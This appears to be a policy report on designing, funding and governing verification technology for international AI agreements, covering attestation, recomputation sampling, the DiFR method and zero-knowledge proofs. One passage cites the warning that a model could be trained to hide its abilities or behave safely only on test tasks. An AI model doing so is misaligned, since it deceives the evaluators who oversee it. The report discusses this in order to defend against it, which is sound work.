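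Baker and colleagues estimate that checking often enough to detect violations several times faster costs about that many times as much. They see little value in detecting a violation a few hours sooner if diplomats will take days to respond.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. In one estimate, Baker and colleagues assume that an Nvidia H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, which would halve the time needed to reach the threshold. The number of clusters also matters, because ten clusters that each divert a tenth of their chips can do as much hidden training as one whole cluster. The states therefore need a limit on the combined total.

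A prover can also cheat by hiding how efficiently it uses its chips. If the verifier assumes that the chips achieve 40% of their top speed but the prover has secretly reached 50%, the prover can finish the declared work in four-fifths of the time. The remaining fifth is enough to perform 10²⁵ operations in 116 days, while every chip appears busy with declared work. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues recommend that the verifier assume high efficiency. However, an honest operator with less efficient software could not then account for all its chip time and might set off a false alarm.

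A low false alarm rate can still produce many accusations. If the states check 50 compliant clusters every week and 1% of the checks raise a false alarm, they will face about 26 false alarms a year. Setting the tolerance for missed violations too low can do as much harm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require the owner to switch off AI hardware wherever the available methods could not give enough assurance. Under such a rule, if the states demanded near-certainty before the technology could provide it, they would shut down inference that both want to keep.

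A specification for the example might look like this:

| Element | Value |
|---|---|
| Object | One declared cluster of 10,000 chips of a named type, and all the work they do |
| Threshold | 5 × 10²⁴ operations of training or undeclared work |
| Missed violations | No more than 5% of violations that reach the threshold |
| False alarms | No more than one a year on an honest cluster |
| Time to detection | 15 days for half the chips, 44 for a quarter, 131 for a tenth |
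| Deadline | Pilot running by the end of 2027 |

The deadline reflects forecasts that AI research will be fully automated in 2028, so a device that met every other requirement in 2030 might arrive too late.

### Who should set the targets

Different partners can contribute different parts of the specification. Negotiators and intelligence analysts should propose the threshold, the tolerance for missed violations and the time to detection. Hyperscalers and frontier labs know how efficiently their clusters run and what a false alarm would cost. Builders can estimate when a device could be ready.

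Government officials should have the final say on what the technology must prove, because many of AIVEC's members would later be provers. IFP expects the government to advise on targets. It also wants companies and national governments to suggest likely agreements, which competitors could then test in mock form. Advice may not be enough if the companies outnumber the officials, so the consortium's rules should let the government reject a specification that is too weak.

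An American consortium cannot decide alone what the technology must prove, because a device is useless for verifying an agreement with China if China rejects the threshold or refuses to hand over the records. IFP wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two governments could compare draft specifications there before either pays for much hardware. They would also need a way to revise the threshold, since better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of operations. The draft treaty lets a technical body choose and update verification methods.

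### Signs that partners have chosen the easy claims

Officials can test whether a proposed claim is too easy to satisfy by assuming it is true and asking what the prover could still do. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes proofs that take milliseconds where earlier ones took minutes. Its framework directly supports a limited guarantee, which is that the client can detect a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the intended one. That may be enough for a customer worried about receiving a cheaper model, but a state worried about a small change that removes a safety restriction would need a stronger guarantee.

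Officials can also sort the consortium's projects by which of Baker and colleagues' four checks they address. Companies have a commercial reason to work on model identity, but few customers would pay for proof that a cluster has no hidden uses. If the consortium has funded five projects on model identity and none on hidden uses after a year, its priorities probably reflect commercial demand.

Officials should keep dated versions of the specification and require a written reason whenever someone raises the threshold or loosens a tolerance, particularly after a device has failed a test. They should also check whether the builders have assumed a dishonest supplier or a hostile state, because a method that meets every numerical requirement against a dishonest supplier can still fail against a hostile state.

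Starting with an easy claim can still be sensible. Amodo expects the technology to become more robust and more precise in steps, and an early pilot can teach engineers how to work inside a real data center. Before funding that pilot, the consortium should choose the next, harder claim and set a deadline for it, so that the partners cannot quietly treat the easy claim as the finished product.

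## Choosing a form for the partnership and paying for it

After agreeing on a specification, the partners still need someone to build the device, someone to pay for it, and a way for the engineers to question the companies that hold the confidential information. In the inference-only example, they have until the end of 2027 to get a pilot running, so a partnership that takes two years to set up would not start work until after the deadline.

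The partners can choose among five forms or combine them. A consortium is a single body in which government, companies and funders make decisions together. In a government research program, an agency picks the projects and pays for them. A bilateral agreement binds one agency and one company. A focused research organisation is a nonprofit with a single team, a fixed budget and an end date. A prize pays whoever solves a published problem.

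| Form | Who decides | Who pays | Who owns the results | Speed | Access to company secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The members, or a board they appoint | Members, donors and government | Depends on the membership agreement | Slow to start, because many parties must accept the terms | Potentially wide, but competitors are in the room |
| Government research program | The agency | Taxpayers | Usually the research teams, with some rights for government | Months of selection, then a year or more of work | Little, unless companies take part |
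| Bilateral agreement | The agency and the company | Usually each side bears its own costs | Negotiated each time | Fast, with only two parties | Deep, but for one company |
| Focused research organisation | Its director, within a fixed mission | Donors, government or both | The organisation, which can publish everything | Fast once it has money | Only what companies volunteer |
| Prize | Judges applying published rules | Donors, companies or government, and only for success | Usually the winners, unless the rules require open release | Fast to launch, with no guarantee of a result | Almost none |

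### A consortium led by CAISI and industry

IFP proposed AIVEC because no existing organisation is responsible for having verification technology ready if an agreement suddenly needs it. AIVEC would set targets and dates, then keep a roadmap for each technology, give grants directly to engineering teams, arrange testbeds and run prize competitions. It would coordinate the construction of data centers whose inference outsiders can verify. It would also advise the US government on policy, inform its diplomats, and give the labs a place to keep discussing verification with one another.

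This is a lot of work for a new body, and some of it can wait. The 2027 pilot needs the targets, the grants and one testbed. Policy advice will be more useful once a device exists. IFP allows for such choices, saying AIVEC could take several forms, with more or less government participation and different priorities.

IFP wants CAISI to lead AIVEC jointly with industry but does not explain how the two would divide decisions or settle disagreements. If CAISI keeps control of the claim, the test plan and the red team, an industry co-leader could take charge of the engineering roadmap and the hardware supply. It is harder to decide who should award grants, because CAISI has too few hardware specialists to judge every design, and many industry members would be applying for the money or competing with applicants. An executive director whom neither side can dismiss alone could award the grants and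 publish the reasons.

The strongest of IFP's three reasons for involving government is that officials know what an agreement would need, and no company can supply that knowledge. IFP also thinks that the leading labs may not cooperate deeply without official leadership, but three of them have since started planning a joint body on their own. The third reason, that official participation would build confidence in the technology, holds mainly in the United States, since IFP concedes that American involvement might make foreign governments trust the technology less. IFP would ideally like several governments to take part in the research or at least be able to observe it, but it considers a quick start more important than international support. That priority is reasonable for a first prototype, but keeping it until the design was finished would be a mistake, because Chinese engineers would then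 see the design only when changes had become expensive.

Donors could set up a version of the partnership alone, under what IFP calls the "general manager" model. It would not have to wait for Congress, and CAISI's next change of director would not disrupt it. But it would have no authority to say which claims matter to negotiators and no right to help from the intelligence agencies' best hackers. Organisers could avoid most of these drawbacks by founding a nonprofit now and writing CAISI's powers over the specification and the tests into the nonprofit's charter, even if CAISI at first contributes two people and no money.

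Nobody had announced the founding of AIVEC by early December 2026. The nearest equivalent is the standards body that the labs are planning. OpenAI said on September 15 that the largest AI companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they are modelling it on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American brokers. The companies hope to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, so the labs would be copying its private structure without its government oversight.

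AIVEC would build tools for checking whether the members of a standards body obey its rules. The new standards authority could therefore become a customer for verification technology, and perhaps a funder, if it adopts rules that its members cannot otherwise check. The same is true of the White House accord on AI safety that six technology companies have signed. At a meeting on December 3, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors of model safety by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Those auditors may eventually want better tools, but the White House's announced milestones do not include developing any.

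### Why NIST's existing consortium is not enough

NIST already runs an AI consortium, which it says has brought together more than 280 organisations. NIST's member list (2024) includes Google, IBM and Hugging Face alongside Indiana University, the Free Software Foundation, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, and IFP itself. Any organisation that can contribute expertise, products, data or models may apply, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* adds that NIST planned to choose participants on a first-come, first-served basis.

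Wide membership helps when the product is a voluntary standard, because people are more likely to follow guidance they helped write. But it hinders work that depends on sharing secrets. A chip designer is unlikely to tell 280 organisations, some of which make competing chips, how its firmware protects a signing key.

The consortium also works on a different subject. Its six task groups cover topics such as evaluation methods, templates for documenting AI systems, and chemical and biological security. One group has "verification" in its name, but its job is to help people determine whether an AI system meets its design requirements, not whether a rival is obeying an agreement.

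In May 2026 NIST removed "Safety" from the consortium's name and refocused it on measurement, innovation and adoption. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope. An organisation that had joined to work on safety could end up in a group promoting the use of American AI. AIVEC's founders could guard against such a change by requiring a large majority of members to approve any new purpose and by letting the nonprofit continue the original work if CAISI withdraws.

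AIVEC would do better with perhaps a dozen core members who see confidential designs, and a much larger group that comments on published specifications. NIST's consortium could be that larger group.

### Government programs

Project Vela shows what a government can achieve when it is the only customer. ARPA divided the program into Vela Uniform, which studied underground nuclear explosions, Vela Sierra, which used ground-based instruments to detect explosions above ground, and Vela Hotel, which put detectors on satellites. ARPA set the goal and paid, the company TRW built the satellites, and Los Alamos and Sandia supplied the detectors. The first pair of satellites reached orbit in October 1963, days after the Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect.

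The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. Vela Uniform, the American research program on detecting underground tests, continued and paid for a network of identical seismographs in dozens of countries. Researchers anywhere could use the records, and geologists relied on them to work out how the plates of the earth's crust move. The open data also let scientists outside the American government examine how well seismic detection worked. A rival would want to do the same with an AI verification device before relying on it.

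The DARPA program that IFP proposes would pay for complete prototypes of verification technology. A contractor building a device for a modern AI cluster would need a company's trade secrets from the first month, whereas ARPA did not need any to build a seismograph.

AI Forge, a program that DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) developed in close collaboration with CAISI, involves AI companies from the start. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced 15 research challenges, which officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies had worked out with AI companies. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) reports that eight frontier companies attended the program's workshop. The challenges concern interpretability, keeping AI systems under control, and resistance to attack. These three areas do not include checking what runs inside a data center, so AI Forge is useful here mainly as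 an example of how to organise such work.

A nonprofit called Riverside Research administers the program. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, Riverside sends universities a call for proposals and passes their submissions to a Governing Council. The council invites some teams to present in person and then picks the winners. Riverside negotiates the contracts, and each winning team has 12 months to produce results it can demonstrate. This lets the sponsors retain control over which projects are chosen while an outside organisation handles the paperwork.

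DARPA first expected projects to cost between $750,000 and $3 million or more, but the first round had a limit of $1.5 million. According to a Department of War statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, AI Forge has $40 million, enough for 26 projects at that limit before any administrative costs. DARPA's first request drew nearly 130 responses, but GovSignals, which runs the program's website, lists no active projects or published results.

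Several of AI Forge's rules would obstruct verification research. The program excludes national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Sandia. In the first round, teams get computing power through the cloud, so they cannot cut a cable or replace firmware. A year is also a short time to build hardware. A verification program could keep the nonprofit administrator and the council while admitting the laboratories and giving teams hardware they can modify. NSF may have the money for this. It has set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for its X-Labs, independent research organisations that take on problems too large for ordinary university labs. IFP notes that using this money for verification would not require a new appropriation.

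### Agreements with one company at a time

CAISI already has agreements with five companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Cumhuriyet's *Başlıca şirketler ABD'ye yapay zeka modelleri için test erişimi sağlayacak*. The new agreements provide for testing before a model's release and for "targeted research" on AI capabilities and security. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with some or all safeguards removed, so that it can see what the models can do.

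Companies will evidently give a government agency very sensitive material when no competitor is present. But access to a model reveals little about the cluster that runs it. As CAISI describes them, the agreements do not give its staff network layouts, records of what each cluster did, or permission to attach a device. Nvidia, whose firmware matters most for attestation, is not one of the five companies.

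CAISI could ask Google and Microsoft to extend their agreements. Both companies are hyperscalers as well as AI developers, so an extension could open both models and data centers to verification research. IFP also suggests that CAISI sign contracts with labs to support work on verification technology, which would give the labs a reason to assign engineers to it.

Bilateral agreements become awkward when several companies have to use the same device. CAISI's engineers might learn from Google that a network tap slows its cluster, and learn the fix from Microsoft, but be unable to share it with Google. Combining the two forms therefore makes sense. The consortium can develop the common design, and each company can sign a separate agreement with CAISI covering the details it will not show its competitors.

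### One team with a deadline

In an essay for IFP, Ammann and Dalrymple propose a research program or a focused research organisation that would spend about $30 million over three years. Its engineers would build a security processor that would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and could check claims about the chip's work. The goal is a prototype that works in realistic conditions, which is level 5 or 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. Industry would then turn the prototype into a product using public specifications.

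The essay compares this form with a DARPA-style program. An agency can pay several teams to try different approaches at once, while a single organisation can move faster because its chip designers, programmers and security experts work together every day. Ammann and Dalrymple warn most strongly against scattered academic grants, which they expect to produce slow, incremental work with little relevance to the newest hardware. AI Forge's one-year university projects could have the same problems unless someone is responsible for combining their results.

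A focused organisation cannot make anyone cooperate, so the plan depends on the goodwill of the labs, hyperscalers and chip designers with whom it calls for close contact throughout. The new processor would be useless unless a chip designer agreed to make room for it. The three-year timetable, which would run to the end of 2029, is also too slow for the inference-only example. The same form would suit the 2027 pilot better if the team worked on devices that attach to existing machines, because these do not have to wait for a new generation of chips.

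### Prizes for narrow problems

Prizes work when the sponsor can state the goal precisely but does not know which team or method will reach it. The sponsor pays only for success, so it can set an ambitious goal without risking much money. IFP proposes starting with small competitions in which entrants use their own equipment, so that nobody has to select teams or ship hardware.

One of IFP's suggested problems is to work out from power draw, temperature and chip usage whether a data center is training models or running them. Early evidence suggests this may be trivial when the operator doesn't disguise the work. A prize would therefore pay for an answer that engineers nearly have, unless the rules reward methods that still work when the operator tries to defeat them.

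The other suggestion is to speed up zero-knowledge proofs, a form of cryptography that can show that a particular model produced a particular answer while revealing nothing else. The mathematics works, but the proofs need far too much computing to use on frontier models. ZPrize, a series of competitions with industry funding, has already tried to reduce the computing that such cryptography needs. IFP reports that ZPrize paid out over $4 million, that average speed-ups ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, and that one category reached 150 times. The organisers released all the entries as open source.

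These are large gains for the money, but verification may need larger ones. If, for illustration, a proof took 10,000 times as much computing as the work it covers, a speed-up of 11.3 times would reduce that to about 885 times, and a speed-up of 150 times would reduce it to about 67. No operator would run a cluster with that much overhead. Sponsors should also expect less from a prize for a device that has to work inside a real data center, because outside entrants have no way to test one.

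Federal agencies may run prize competitions under 15 U.S.C. § 3719, which Congress passed in 2010. The head of an agency may have a private nonprofit administer the competition, and the prize money can combine federal and private funds. CAISI is an office inside NIST, so someone above its director would probably have to approve the agreement. The law forbids the agency head to give "any special consideration to any private sector entity in return for a donation". If Nvidia paid half the prize money, for example, the agency head could not give it easier rules for its chips or promise it future contracts in exchange.

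The law also bars the government from taking a share of an entrant's intellectual property without written consent, so anyone who wants open designs has to put that condition in the rules at the start. Cash prizes can go only to American citizens, permanent residents and companies based in the United States, so a British team or a Chinese university would need a separate prize with private money. If donors set up such a prize entirely outside government, the ban on favouring donors would probably not apply either, so they should write an equivalent into their own rules.

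### What could start in time

For a pilot by the end of 2027, the quickest arrangement is a small nonprofit that hires or funds one engineering team, borrows hardware from one hyperscaler, and works to a specification from CAISI. Bilateral agreements would cover confidential information. The nonprofit could become AIVEC once more companies join, and by then its founders would know which terms had caused trouble. Meanwhile, DARPA and NSF could fund approaches that take longer, such as new chip designs.

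IFP also favours running several efforts at once because there may be little time. But a field of some 50 people may be too small to staff them all. If AIVEC, DARPA and a new research organisation each advertised for ten hardware security engineers in the same month, they would mostly be competing for the same people. The funders should agree on who hires first, and the long-term programs should spend their first year training people.

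### The price of a testbed

Hardware is the largest single purchase, at over $3 million for a rack and perhaps tens of millions for a good prototyping cluster. If the cluster costs $30 million, its share of the $84 million a year that IFP recommends for CAISI is:

30 ÷ 84 ≈ 0.36, or 36%

Buying the cluster would take more than a third of an $84 million annual budget, before CAISI paid any engineers. Spreading the purchase over three years would reduce the share to 12% a year. But CAISI's current budget is about $10 million, so the cluster would cost as much as the center's entire budget for three years.

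| How the partners obtain a $30 million cluster | Left from $84 million | Left from $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI buys it in one year | $54 million | $20 million short |
| Philanthropy pays half | $69 million | $5 million short |
| Companies give or lend it | $84 million | $10 million |

Under today's budget, only the last row leaves CAISI any money, so IFP wants AIVEC to get its hardware from AI companies and hyperscalers instead of buying it. Hardware from a hyperscaler also matches what real data centers contain, and it may come with engineers who know how to run it.

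Donated hardware still costs money to run. A cluster that draws one megawatt all year consumes 8,760 megawatt-hours, which at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour comes to about $700,000. Somebody also has to house and repair it, and replace the parts that researchers destroy. Companies may prefer to give machines they are about to retire. Old machines are good for learning how to break into an enclosure, but a device that works on them may fail on current ones.

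The partners can also delay the largest expense. Researchers can try out a power meter or network tap on one or two servers for roughly $1 million or less. They need a rack to test whether the device works with the dense cabling and cooling of a modern data center, and a cluster to test whether it detects training spread across many groups of chips. If each purchase depends on results from the previous stage, the partners won't buy a cluster to test a design that has already failed on two servers.

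Companies need a reason to contribute to verification research. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, an AI research effort, relies on contributions from companies that hope to earn revenue later (Host, 2026, *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*). Verification offers less prospect of revenue because most of the technology is, in IFP's view, too far from the market for industry to develop alone. A chip designer might still contribute so that the first devices fit its products, and a hyperscaler might want a say in anything that could later become compulsory in its data centers. Both motives can produce useful hardware, but they also give donors an interest in the result.

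### What philanthropy can pay for

Philanthropists do not need an appropriation from Congress, so they can hire a director, rent a laboratory and order the first servers before public money arrives. They can also pay salaries closer to what industry offers. Donations of $10 million a year would equal both CAISI's current budget and the yearly cost of the organisation that Ammann and Dalrymple propose.

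None of the sums above is a philanthropic grant for AI verification. AI Forge's $40 million is public money for other subjects, and ZPrize's $4 million came from industry and went to cryptography in general. A new funder would learn more by asking Amodo, Lucid Computing and OpenMined who supports them now and how much their pilots have cost. IFP thinks a new wave of American philanthropy may cover the basic research, in which case NSF should spend its limited funds on something else.

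Donated money is least reliable for maintenance. A foundation may pay for a first prototype but lose interest by the fourth year of firmware updates, when an agreement could depend on them. The partners should therefore decide before the pilot ends whether money for maintenance will come from government, the data center operators or the future agreement.

### Terms to put in writing

The agreement should separate what each partner already owned from what the project creates. AI Forge requires teams to disclose their existing intellectual property and expects them to release new work under a permissive open-source licence. DARPA told universities not to respond if they could not accept shared intellectual property. It first gave the MIT licence as an example, but the program now encourages Apache 2.0, which, unlike MIT, includes an explicit patent licence. Without one, a company could publish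 a verification design and later demand payment from everyone who builds it.

A licence for verification technology also needs to cover the other side. In the inference-only example, each state will want to inspect the design and perhaps manufacture its own copies, which a licence limited to American companies would not allow. Export controls may restrict what the partners can send to China even when the licence allows it. The partners should ask for an official ruling before they build a controlled component into the device.

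The most predictable dispute is over publication, because researchers will want to report weaknesses that a company wants to keep quiet. The agreement can give each company 30 days to remove its trade secrets from a draft, but no right to stop researchers from reporting that a device failed. If a weakness also affects machines in commercial use, the company should have a fixed period to repair it before the weakness is published. Ammann and Dalrymple want development to be open from the start so that outside experts can find flaws and come to trust the design.

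The hardware terms have to specify what researchers may do with the machines. A loan agreement that requires them to return the machines in good condition rules out much of the research. Researchers need written permission to open servers, replace firmware and destroy an agreed number of chips. The owner should also specify whether its staff may watch the tests and how long the researchers can keep the machines.

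Any partner may leave, including the government. A departing company should not be able to take back its cluster in the middle of a test or cancel licences it has already granted. It and the remaining partners should stay bound by their confidentiality obligations to each other. Six months' notice would give the others time to find a replacement. The partners should also decide early who pays if an experimental device interrupts a commercial service, because lawyers will otherwise raise the question just before the device is installed.

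Competition law affects the labs most, since they are rivals. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement among competitors solely to limit output as illegal whatever its motive, but weigh the benefits and harms of a restraint that is part of a legitimate collaboration. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, contrasts labs that agree to slow their development with labs that invest jointly in safety research and each set their own timetable. An agreement to slow down could count as a limit on output, while joint research on those terms is much easier to defend. By the same reasoning, labs that jointly build a device for checking a limit on training face less legal risk than labs that agree on the limit.

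The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection under competition law. It directs courts to weigh a venture's benefits and harms. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, anyone who successfully sues them can generally recover only actual damages instead of triple damages. The law firm Holland & Knight considers this protection partial where labs coordinate the pace of development, and suggests involving the government and perhaps seeking new legislation. Dario Amodei, who in September called on labs to coordinate, acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or a waiver of the competition rules.

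Having a CAISI official at AIVEC's meetings does not exempt the labs from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support prices, and the Supreme Court held that such knowledge gave them no immunity. AIVEC's role as a forum for the labs therefore needs firm limits. Lawyers should approve the agenda and attend the meetings. Members should not discuss prices, release dates or plans for new clusters. When engineers need figures on a lab's chip usage, the lab can give those figures to CAISI or the nonprofit's staff, who would show the other members only combined results.

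## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

The verification system will handle far more sensitive material than rival labs share in meetings, where lawyers can limit what they tell each other. Checking that a cluster runs only inference requires examining records of the model, its code and its customers' requests. A human inspector would remember what was in them. Harack argues that software is safer, because programmers can write it to keep and transmit only what the job needs, and both sides can read all of its code before it runs.

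### What each side has to hide

The verifier also has secrets to protect. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who knew the questions could prepare the model for them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that developers could train a model to hide its abilities, or to behave safely, only on specific test tasks. Questions also leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of roughly half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls protecting both sides at once "mutual privacy".

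| Secret | Who holds it | Who must not see it | What a leak would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Frontier lab | The verifier, other labs, the hyperscaler hosting the model | Running the model, or studying it for weaknesses |
| Training data and code | Frontier lab | The verifier and, above all, other labs | Building a similar model |
| Customers' requests and answers | Frontier lab and hyperscaler | Everyone else | Exposure of private, commercial or military business |
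| Signing keys in the chips | Chip designer | Everyone, including the machine's operator | Forged attestation |
| Test questions and the choice of samples | Verifier | The prover, and any partner working for it | Passing the test while breaking the rule |

The party most interested in a lab's secrets may be another member of the partnership. Google, for example, could host a competitor's cluster while helping to design the device that reads that cluster's records. Even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive, according to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026).

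### Attestation with confidential computing

In confidential computing, the protected part of the machine is called an enclave. Trask and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to derive a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so that anyone can recognise the signature of a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a fresh key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. An operator who reads the memory sees only scrambled data.
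3. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte. The chip signs the hashes together with a random number that the verifier has just sent, so the operator can't reuse an old report.
4. The verifier compares the hashes with those of software it has already examined. If they match, both sides send in their data.

A hash is informative only if the verifier can build the same software from its source code and get an identical file. The lowest layers, including the chip's firmware, are closed-source, so the verifier has to trust the chip designer for those.

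For the inference-only claim, every chip would have to attest that it was running approved inference software. Inference code contains trade secrets, so Trask and colleagues let the lab black out sensitive passages. A program then confirms that the hidden passages call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The two states might try a similar list that leaves out the usual functions for training, but a determined programmer could rebuild them from the multiplications that inference also needs.

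The guarantee holds unless the operator and the chip designer work together against the user. A hospital renting a cloud server can reasonably assume they won't, but a government may be able to order both companies to do so. China would have to believe that Nvidia was not helping Washington, and the United States would have to believe that Huawei was not helping Beijing. The operator also has the chip in its own building, where it can attempt physical attacks.

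Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, measured how much confidential computing slowed GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the platform, report a slowdown of about 7% for ordinary inference. With a tool for examining the model's internal activity attached, the slowdown rose to at least 33%, mainly because the tool required many more messages across the encrypted link between the ordinary processor and the AI chips. A partnership that wants to examine models' internal activity should plan for the larger slowdown.

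*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, describes current versions as generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory. Progress requires chip designers to extend the protection across large clusters and explain their firmware to outsiders. Hyperscalers have to turn the protection on and allow the signed reports to be shared externally, and labs have to supply code that others can inspect and rebuild. Anthropic has made a start by publishing a white paper with the security firm Irregular on running inference with protected weights.

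### Re-running a sample in a trusted facility

Recomputation relies less on the prover's chips, because the check takes place elsewhere. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that the states build, inspect and guard together. For the inference-only claim, it could work like this:

1. For each segment of work, the cluster produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the weights, code, inputs and outputs without revealing them. The verifier receives the string.
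2. The verifier then picks segments at random. If it picked them earlier, the prover could make sure that those segments were clean.
3. The prover sends the full data for the chosen segments, encrypted, to the neutral data center. Machines there confirm that the data match the commitments.
4. The machines re-run each segment, compare the result with the record and check that the work was inference.
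5. The verdict leaves the building, and the machines erase everything else.

Suppose that a fraction *f* of the segments breaks the rule and the verifier re-runs *n* of them. Each random pick misses the violations with probability 1 − *f*, so all *n* picks miss them with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Share of segments that break the rule | Re-runs for a 95% chance of catching one |
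|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |

For small violations, the number of re-runs needed is roughly 3 divided by *f*. This number barely depends on the total number of segments, so a cluster ten times larger does not need a larger sample. In the specification for the 10,000-chip cluster, the smallest diversion was a tenth of the chips. A prover who recorded that much training as inference would probably be caught within 29 re-runs.

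Re-running segments takes little computing power. If a segment is one minute's work by an eight-chip server, the cluster produces 54 million segments in 30 days. Re-running 3,000 of them would take one similar server 50 hours. It may take less time, because a verifier can process a finished text all at once instead of word by word, which *DiFR* says is often three to five times faster.

These numbers assume that a re-run always exposes a bad segment. If it does so only half the time, the verifier needs twice as many re-runs. A prover might also design code and data to fool partial re-runs, and Baker and colleagues list detecting this as an open problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

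The records also have to be complete. If the prover leaves its training out of the record, *f* is zero and no number of re-runs will find it. Network taps could supply a record that the prover does not control.

### Chips that give slightly different answers

Re-running a segment also has to give a comparable result, which is difficult because AI chips round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order in which the numbers are added. That order can change with the number of other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* cites an experiment by He (2025) in which a model answered the same request 1,000 times, with settings that should have removed all randomness, and produced 80 different answers. A verifier that required identical results would therefore repeatedly accuse honest operators.

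*DiFR* deals with this by removing the deliberate randomness and measuring what is left. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model scores every possible token, then the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A number called the seed determines the whole sequence of noise.

In the main version, Token-DiFR, the prover and verifier share the seed. The verifier feeds the recorded text through the agreed model, adds the same noise and works out which token it would have chosen at each point. It then calculates:

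gap = total for the verifier's token − total for the recorded token

The gap is zero when the tokens match. Rounding normally changes the chosen token only when two tokens were almost tied, so it leaves a small gap. A different model or different settings produce more and larger gaps. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the range it has measured on compliant machines.

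Karvonen, Reuter and their coauthors tested Token-DiFR on three open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When the operator had secretly compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each, Token-DiFR detected this almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Milder compression of the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. An operator could fool a simpler statistical test, but not Token-DiFR, by adjusting the level of randomness.

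The method did worse when the researchers accepted several types of chip as honest. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the standard version could no longer reliably detect a small change in the randomness setting, although it could when the verifier used the same chips and software as the operator. Hyperscalers should therefore equip the neutral data center with the same hardware they use, and replace it when they upgrade their own.

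A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal activity. It needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit compression, but the operator has to change its software to save the fingerprints.

False alarms follow the same formula as detections. *DiFR* measures its performance at a false alarm rate of 1%. If each of 300 honest segments had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one false alarm would also be about 95%. When a segment fails, the verifier should therefore re-run more work from the same period before accusing anyone.

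Labs would have to supply the weights, exact software versions and seeds. Hyperscalers would have to store the records until the verifier has drawn its sample. Chip designers could make the comparison easier by providing software that always adds numbers in the same order. That removes much of the variation as long as the chip and the rest of the software stay the same.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

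Zero-knowledge proofs could handle some of these checks without a neutral data center. The lab first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights. After running the model, it generates a proof that those weights produced the recorded answer. The verifier can check this proof without seeing the weights. The guarantee comes from cryptography, so neither side has to trust the other's chips.

The obstacle is still the amount of computation that proofs require. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. *DiFR* cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days, which assumes a separate pass for every token. *Sable* (2026) puts the same system's proving time at 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token. At that rate, 2,000 tokens would take about 13 minutes, if one proof can cover a finished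 text.

| System | Model | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 30.2 | Yes |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.48–0.75 | No |
| FlashProve | A much larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token | 0.56 per parameter used | Yes |

Faster chips account for only part of the improvement. FlashProve still takes roughly 110 times as long as inference. Inference requires about two operations per parameter and token, which take 0.005 picoseconds at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the speed assumed for each chip in the example cluster. FlashProve takes 0.56 picoseconds.

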